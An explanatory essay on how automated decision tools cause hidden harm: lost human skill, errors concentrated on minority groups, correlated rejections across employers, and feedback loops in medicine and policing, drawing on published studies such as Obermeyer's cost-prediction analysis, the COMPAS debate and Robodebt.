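In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more chances to fly manually. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not checked whether airlines did so and had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

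The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. Tests didn't make up for this, because the FAA allowed pilots to use some automation in them. A pilot who evaluated other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

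Asking pilots how much they practise may not help either. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. As a group, the pilots still scored below the FAA's standards when they flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments.

The FAA replied that it had already tightened its training rules, which would require airlines by 2019 to train pilots in more manual manoeuvres and test them on manually flown arrivals and departures. The auditors were not satisfied because the FAA had not explained how it knew this would be enough practice. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes further. It makes every pilot responsible for being fully capable of flying the aircraft manually and recommends that airlines identify suitable occasions for practice on ordinary flights, but airlines don't have to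 follow it.

Airline flying is also good evidence for automation. The auditors say improvements in automated systems contributed to the country's "impressive safety record", and pilots achieved that record while flying by hand perhaps a tenth of the time. The practice rules may be one reason automation worked, but nobody has tested this by removing them.

### When is lost skill harmless?

Lost skill does no harm if the tool is reliable enough. Few people can work out a square root by hand, but that doesn't matter because calculators are almost never wrong and are easy to replace. The clinic's program isn't that reliable. Only the radiologists can find the cancers it leaves unmarked, so if they lose skill, patients suffer even while the program is on. The tool also has to stay reliable, and people have to notice if it doesn't. If a program slowly gets worse on scans from a new machine, nobody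 sees a reason to start retraining the radiologists.

A second, independent check can also make up for lost skill. The clinic's radiologists miss eight cancers in every 100, all of them left unmarked by the program. Suppose a second radiologist reads every scan without seeing the program's marks and finds six in ten of the cancers it leaves unmarked, as the clinic's radiologists did before they had it. If her misses are unrelated to theirs, she will find about five of the eight, bringing the total found to 97. If she uses the same program and has picked up the same habits, she will find only one or two. Two readers who rely on the same program are not really independent, and neither are two programs that tend to miss the same cancers. The second radiologist must also keep her own skill, so this arrangement reduces the number of people who have to practise but doesn't remove the need for practice.

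Finally, lost skill matters less when the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, because then nobody has to take over in a hurry. Gan and Gan find that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay decisions or suspend the service. A pilot in flight or a doctor treating an infant with low oxygen can't wait for a system to restart, while a screening clinic whose program fails can hold the scans for three days with little risk. But if the program's maker goes out of business and a replacement takes six months, the clinic will have to rely on radiologists who now find only 70 cancers in 100 without it.

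## Who bears the errors?

Suppose a tool makes mistakes on 3% of a majority group, which is 90% of the population, and on 23% of a minority group, which is the other 10%. Out of 1,000 people, it gets 27 of the 900 in the majority wrong and 23 of the 100 in the minority. That is 50 mistakes, so the tool is 95% accurate. It would meet a buyer's requirement of 95% accuracy, even though nearly half of its mistakes fall on a tenth of the people.

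An overall benefit can hide the same pattern. If every cancer the invented clinic's program fails to mark is in a woman with dense breast tissue, those women bear all the harm from a program that helps patients on average.

### Where uneven errors come from

Errors can fall unevenly because software that learns from examples tends to do worse on groups that supplied few of them. The same shortage makes the problem hard to detect. If a tester tries the 95% accurate tool on 200 people, only about 20 will belong to the minority. If the tool's true error rate for the minority is 23%, there is about a one-in-eight chance that it will make two or fewer mistakes on those 20 people, giving a measured error rate of 10% or less.

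Uneven errors can also arise because developers often can't measure what they want to predict, so they train the software on something easier to record. A policing tool meant to predict crime predicts recorded crime, which also depends on where the police look. If the substitute measure is too low for one group, even an accurate prediction of it will be too low for that group.

Uneven errors can also last for years because nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. About 60% of the 3.4 million applicants had no race on record. The researchers could check for unequal treatment of Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions.

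Even with labels, the result depends on how one adds up the cases. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. American regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a warning sign, and the overall rate for Black applicants was nine-tenths of the rate for white applicants. But at 10.6% of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues could check, the rate for Black applicants was below the four-fifths threshold by more than chance would explain, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still have identical overall rates for men and women.

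### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic example of a poor stand-in. American hospitals and insurers were using commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

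At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

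The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally good for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. However, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and unequal treatment by them. The score therefore made a Black patient who was sick but had received little care appear healthier than she was.

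This product would have passed a failure-based test. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated it along with nine others, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Cost was a reasonable thing to predict, because the programmes were partly meant to save money and sicker people usually cost more.

The researchers then trained three tools that differed only in what they predicted. Among the highest-scoring patients, 14.1% were Black when the tool predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a tool could achieve than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses rather than a prediction of them. The number of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for how much extra care would help a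 patient, since the sickest patients may not be the ones it would help most.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result came from past records, so it shows the bias could be reduced but doesn't measure how many patients later got better care. After the paper appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software. They told the company to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate.

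### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

Choosing a better target won't settle every dispute. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each went on to reoffend.

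Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. TPR is the hit rate and FPR is the false-alarm rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Suppose a tool has a hit rate of 60% and a PPV of 70% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffend and a fifth of group B do.

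| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Others flagged, if 70% of flags are right | 129 | 51 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 26% | 6% |

A law-abiding member of group A is four times as likely to be falsely flagged as one in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. A developer could adjust the tool so that both groups have a false-alarm rate of 15% and the hit rate stays at 60%. But then 80% of flags would be correct in group A and only 50% in group B, so flagged members of group B could object that the flag is much weaker evidence about them. If the base rates differ, a tool can have the same false-alarm rate, hit rate and share of correct flags in both groups only if it never raises a false alarm or never catches anybody.

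In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Even if COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and hit rate for both groups, this difference would make its false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also had a higher hit rate for Black defendants. The reoffending rates come from criminal records, so they partly reflect how closely the police watch each group.

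Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The measure that matters most depends on what happens when the tool flags someone. If a flag leads to a longer sentence, false alarms are the greater harm. In the hospital programme, a flag led to extra care, so the people harmed were those the tool missed. A contract that requires a tool to be "equally accurate for all groups" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of error.

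### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how wrong decisions can build up when people can dispute them only one at a time. From 2015, the government searched for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income recipients had reported to their tax records. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. The software divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

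Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the full year, her A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Averaging is accurate for people with steady wages, so the errors fell on people with casual or interrupted work, who are also more likely to move on and off benefits.

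Robodebt's calculation ran as its designers intended. The agency expected people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Often no official had checked the figures first, which made Robodebt closer to full automation than to decision support. People who still had their payslips could get their debts reduced or cancelled, but this didn't help anyone else.

Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, according to the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023. Recipients were complaining publicly by the end of 2016. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish the ruling, so the scheme continued. The government didn't concede the point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought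 by a recipient, Deanna Amato. When the court approved a settlement for other recipients in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.73 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

### When every institution refuses the same person

Robodebt's victims had only one benefits agency to deal with. If one employer wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can apply to another, but this helps only if the second employer makes different mistakes.

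Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly refuses 10% of suitable applicants. If the ten programs make errors independently, the chance that all of them refuse a given person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the employers all use copies of one program, they all refuse the same 100 people. In both cases, the employers make about 1,000 wrong refusals in 10,000 decisions, and a test of any one program would show the same 10% error rate. The second pattern, in which many institutions wrongly refuse the same people because their tools make similar errors, is called outcome homogenisation.

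The worry grew out of work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers competing for the same applicants can also end up worse off when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before.

Different tools can fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained sets of simple models on data such as US census records. Each model in a set predicted something different, such as a person's income or whether they had health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records. Error rates were almost the same in both cases, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference.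 Checking by race would have missed most of it too, because the overlap was stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

Sharing doesn't always make errors overlap more. The researchers also built image classifiers, some from scratch and some on top of a shared general-purpose model. They expected the shared model to increase the overlap, but errors overlapped most among the classifiers built from scratch.

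*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports overlapping errors in commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken digits, three products failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. All three failed on the same 12.9% of recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

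Improvements in a product did little for people whose recordings, texts or images every product misjudged. Errors that the other two products also made were 27% of those an improving product could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. In one year, Amazon's product for judging whether a text is positive or negative improved by 2.5 percentage points on a set of 12,000 texts. It correctly judged 78 texts that all three products had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that the other two already had wrong.

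Some of this overlap exists because some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin growths, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. On photographs that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together no more often than expected by chance. But the models' overlap varied with skin colour. On the darkest skin, they failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin colour.

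### Language models and real job applicants

Buying language models from different companies may not protect employers from this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but if that trend has continued, today's models may make even more similar errors.

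The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If every firm chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the firms didn't necessarily make a mistake in every case.

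In a second simulation, however, each firm could hire only one person, and on average, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model. A few favoured applicants received many offers, chose the best and left the other jobs to lower-ranked applicants. The average excludes applicants who found no job.

The best evidence on real applicants is the pymetrics study, which covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. It rejected about 42% of applications overall, so independent decisions would have rejected roughly 3% of these people for all four. Of people who applied to ten positions, it rejected 4% for all ten, which was also more than chance would predict. Few of these people had applied to two employers with the same model, but the models all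 scored the same record of how the applicant had played the games, which pymetrics reused for 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected by every firm was about what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the contrast. Real applicants differ in ability, so several employers may have good reason to reject the same weak applicant. The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes, because the data don't include who would have done the job well.

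It seems that no applicant in the data would have been rejected by every model. When the researchers had 495 pymetrics models score 939 of the applicants, even the least successful received recommendations from 52 models. Applicants could therefore reduce their risk of total rejection by applying more widely, but this takes time and money. To bring that risk below 0.1%, they would need to apply to about 25 jobs of the kinds that similar people applied for, compared with 10 if the models' errors had been independent.

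The case for using a variety of algorithms also depends on their quality. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that using many algorithms has an informational advantage over using one, provided the single algorithm is no better than each of the many. If it is much better, switching to a mixture of worse tools would spread mistakes more evenly but also produce more of them. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random.

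### Do human reviewers even things out?

Companies and regulators often rely on a human reviewer to catch a tool's unfair decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, so choosing three of them meant favouring one group.

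Without AI advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other, participants favoured the recommended group 85% to 91% of the time. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real language models, participants' choices showed almost the same bias. In some conditions, the advice influenced even participants who called it poor.

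The experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. The candidates were equally good, so following its recommendations did not lower the quality of the choices, and participants had no real job to fill. Each participant also saw the extreme bias only once, and a single shortlist that favours two white candidates is not evidence of bias. A recruiter who saw hundreds of such lists might notice the pattern, but only if someone tracked which candidates the lists favoured.

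By contrast, experienced child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have reduced the racial disparity that their risk score alone would have produced. They use the score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with a policy of investigating every child with a high score. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The workers investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

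Before the county had the score, the workers investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. They may mostly have carried on as before when the tool was introduced, rather than correcting it. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that their decisions were better. In the original analysis the score alone was more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected one it was slightly less accurate, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

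Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer studied could also correct a score, but rarely did. Of the patients who joined the extra-care programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients whom a better tool predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9%. The doctors saw one patient at a time, and they could not have learned from a single file that a Black patient's score was too low for how sick she was.

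Decision-support tools sometimes correct their users' errors. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. This may be because a low score gave workers a better basis for judgment than a stereotype.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026) found that on a real hiring platform, lists of candidates chosen by recruiters were fairer to both sexes than lists chosen by AI alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues could not search for more candidates, because they could choose only from the five CVs in front of them.

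## How does a tool's use distort the data that judge it?

Suppose the invented clinic uses its own records to check how many of the cancers its radiologists found had been marked by the program. In the first month, the radiologists find 96 of every 100 cancers, including 90 that the program marked, so its hit rate appears to be 94%. Two years later, they find 92, again including 90 that the program marked, and the apparent hit rate rises to 98%. The program looks better because the radiologists now find fewer of the cancers it misses. Its true hit rate is still 90%, but to learn this the clinic would have to trace the women whose cancers came to light later.

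In this case the program affected which cancers people found. Tools can also affect the outcomes themselves, such as who dies or who repays a loan. When they do, even complete records can be misleading.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

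When a model's data change, its owner usually retrains it on newer records. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest enough to add half a percentage point of real risk. The bank first predicts that 10% will default, but 15% do. It retrains the model and predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 20%, where they agree because 10 + 20/2 = 20.

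At 20% the model is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But half of the defaults it predicts happen only because the bank acted on the prediction. The bank can't learn this from its latest records, because every borrower in the group paid the higher rate.

Repeated retraining provably settles on a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and its measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. When the influence is strong, retraining may never settle. For example, an app that sends every driver down whichever of two roads was clear yesterday will jam that road today and recommend the other one tomorrow.

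Choosing the model with the lowest error doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening in one group and a 30% chance in another, and each prediction shifts the real chance in the same direction by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. By the formulas that Perdomo and colleagues give for such cases, retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match what then happens. But predictions of 83% and 17% give the lowest average squared error, and they push the real rates to about 77% and 23%. Those predictions are too extreme, but they also make the outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. A company that tuned its model this way would improve its score by widening the gap between the two groups.

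*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves by a different method that one can always predict social events accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence them. The paper adds that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### More deaths and a better score

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate. Suppose a hospital treats all 200 patients with some disease, and a new model flags the 100 with the worst outlook. Under the usual treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others die. The hospital decides that treating flagged patients is futile and stops. Among the next 200 patients, 60 of the flagged and 20 of the others die.

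A common score for such models is the area under the ROC curve. For a yes/no flag, this is the average of sensitivity (the share of deaths the model flagged) and specificity (the share of survivors it left unflagged). A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the hospital had instead given flagged patients an effective extra treatment.

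| | Usual treatment for all | Flagged patients lose treatment | Flagged patients get extra treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Deaths among 100 unflagged | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 40/60 = 67% | 60/80 = 75% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Specificity | 80/140 = 57% | 80/120 = 67% | 80/160 = 50% |
| Area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Withholding treatment kills 20 more people and raises the score from 0.62 to 0.71, because it widens the gap between the two groups. A doctor on the ward would also see the flagged patients dying, as the model had predicted.

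van Amsterdam and colleagues give a medical example, which is hypothetical but rests on realistic assumptions. A centre wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model expects patients with fast-growing tumours to die soonest, so they go without. But fast-growing tumours respond *better* to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would have helped and gives it to those it doesn't help. The model's score rises.

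In the numerical experiments, harmful models like this appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the score sometimes rose by more than 0.1. These results come from theory and made-up data. The proofs assume that the model divides patients by a single yes/no characteristic, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The results show that the pattern can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how many hospitals have it.

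In coma care, a tool's use could distort the data that judge it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and then withdraw life support, which directly causes the death. If the prediction was wrong, the records will still count it as right.

### When a useful warning looks like a false alarm

In the last column of the table, the model saves 20 lives, but its score falls to 0.50. Because doctors treated the flagged patients effectively, those patients died no more often than the others, so 80 of the 100 flags look like false alarms. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model, a mistake that van Amsterdam and colleagues warn against.

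Retraining could do the same thing automatically. A new model fitted to these records would estimate the flagged patients' risk at an ordinary 20% and stop flagging such patients. Without the extra treatment, their death rate would return to 40 in 100, and the next model would flag them again. Giving the model a record of who received the extra treatment would help, but only if some similar patients had gone without it.

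When the hospital withholds treatment from flagged patients, retraining the model makes the harm harder to see. The original model gave these patients a 40% risk of death, but 60% died. This mismatch between predicted and actual risk, called poor calibration, could alert someone to the problem. The retrained model predicts 60%, and 60% die, so the mismatch disappears and treatment looks even more futile than before.

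Poor calibration isn't proof of harm, though. In the setting they studied, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any treatment that matters. A useful model should therefore also lose some calibration. In the last column, for example, the model predicted a 40% risk of death, but only 20% died.

Acting on a prediction can also preserve an outdated belief. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if a model predicts they have less than a 10% chance of survival. ECMO may later improve enough to save some such patients, but the hospital won't find out because none of them receive it.

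One partial remedy is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. This leaves less data to learn from. If a hospital withholds treatment from every flagged patient, there is no data to learn from for that group unless a randomised comparison group still gets the usual treatment.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

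Because recorded crime depends partly on where the police look, software that learns from police records may send officers back to places they already patrol.

Lum and Isaac examined this in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. The police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The researchers ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

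To study a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Day by day, the algorithm predicted a wider gap in crime between the places it had targeted and the rest of the city. The police records were real, but the patrols and extra crimes were simulated, and the loop depends on the assumed 20%. Critics objected that PredPol didn't predict drug crime and that the study's estimates assumed people take drugs at home, which they don't always do. Lum and Isaac replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, that the loop depends on neither point.

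In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a simpler loop mathematically. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes already recorded there. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually receives all the patrols, though a share proportional to its crime rate would be about 52%. If the rates are equal, the split depends on the starting records and chance.

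This assumes that the police record only what the officer finds. Residents' reports don't depend on where the officer went, and Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. By their formula, if reports count as much as the officer's discoveries and residents of both areas report the same share of crimes, the 11% area gets 53.6% of patrols, which is close to fair. But PredPol's algorithm remained unreliable in their simulations even with many reports. Areas also differ in the share of crimes that residents report. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

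Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the records by discarding a larger share of the officer's discoveries from the area that gets more visits. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in one area and 100 in another, and finds crime on 10% of days in both. The records show 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Keeping 10% of the first area's records and 90% of the second's leaves nine in each, which correctly shows equal crime rates. In simulation, this correction brought patrols close to the fair split. It depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail otherwise.

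### What happened on real streets

The main field trial found no sign of growing racial bias, but it wasn't designed to detect a slow feedback loop. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) analysed an experiment that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police from late 2011 to early 2013. Each day, officers received a patrol map from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

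Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. Days using the algorithm's map alternated with days using the analyst's map in the same divisions, so the analyst could later use anything the algorithm's patrols had added to the records. A bias that grew through those records could have affected both maps. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, which come mostly from the public, so any feedback loop should have been weaker than with drug arrests.

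Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured how patrols affected crime in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police changed the list of crimes the software used to choose target areas. The software kept calculating the old targets without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare areas that officers saw on their maps with similar areas they didn't see. Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 target areas. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, and racial disparities in traffic arrests grew.

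The direction of a loop can therefore depend on the type of crime. A patrol that deters burglars leaves fewer burglaries on record, so the software later sends fewer patrols to that area, which dampens the loop. The area then looks safer than it would be without patrols, just as the well-treated patients looked healthier than they were. A patrol that catches more speeding drivers adds to the record and could attract more patrols. That probably didn't happen in this jurisdiction, because the software's list didn't include traffic incidents.

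Feedback loops can also arise without sophisticated software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot-spot policing, an older method that uses simple statistics to send officers where past crimes cluster. Both methods became biased. The software was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse than hot-spot policing over a longer period. In some simulations the software sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

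### People who learn the tool's bias

Developers often train and test software on people's judgements, such as radiologists' readings of scans. If using the software changes those judgements, the standard it has to meet changes too.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

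New participants answered "more sad" 50% of the time before working with this network and 61% of the time in the last of six rounds with it. They gave their own answer to each group before seeing the network's, so they weren't copying it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

The network exaggerated the bias because its training answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common answer is the best strategy when the faces don't help predict the answer. This suggests the risk is greatest where human experts disagree most.

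They also varied whether participants thought the answers came from an AI, which the trials that showed doctors planted errors did not do. When the network disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it was a person. So the label itself affected how often people changed their answers, at least when judging faces.

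Good advice can spread in the same way. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had influenced them equally. So a hospital can't rely on its staff to tell it whether a tool has changed their judgement.

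The experiment with faces followed the bias from people to a network and then to new people. A full loop would also include training another network on the new people's answers. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the learned bias lasts. If it fades overnight, it is less likely to build up over years.

### When is a loop weak?

A prediction can change an outcome only if somebody acts on it and the action makes a difference. Kentucky's judges often overruled the recommendations that came with defendants' risk scores, so the scores had less effect on who went free than the law intended. If a hospital withholds an ineffective treatment because of a model's prediction, the patients' death rate stays the same, and their outcomes remain a fair test of the model's accuracy.

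Loops are also weaker when the records don't depend on the tool. Police usually learn of a murder whether or not a patrol was nearby, but they rarely learn of drug use unless an officer sees it. The clinic could use a regional cancer registry, whose records depend less on the program because they would include women whose cancers other hospitals diagnosed later. Measured against those records, the program's hit rate would be 90% in both years.

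## Why can a harmful tool pass its tests?

A tool that does slow harm can pass every test it is given before people rely on it. Testing at that stage still seems safer than waiting, because a tool's use can distort the records by which people later judge it. Early testers can also choose the cases and find out the right answers in advance, and their tests prevent many accidents.

### What ordinary tests catch

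The most basic test measures accuracy on cases the developers held out while building the tool. A program that has only memorised its training scans will do badly on new ones. Stress tests use unusually difficult cases, such as blurred scans or scans from an unfamiliar machine. In red-teaming, people try to make the product fail, for example by getting a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. If someone had tried Arkansas's home-care algorithm on a few diabetic patients whose correct hours of care they knew, they would probably have found its error before it affected anyone.

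Fault analysis starts from the design. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* describes one method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the functions of each component or the steps of a process, work out how each could go wrong, and identify the causes and effects. Engineers analysing the clinic's program might realise that it could attach one woman's marks to another woman's scan. An accuracy test might miss this because the tester feeds in scans one at a time from tidy files.

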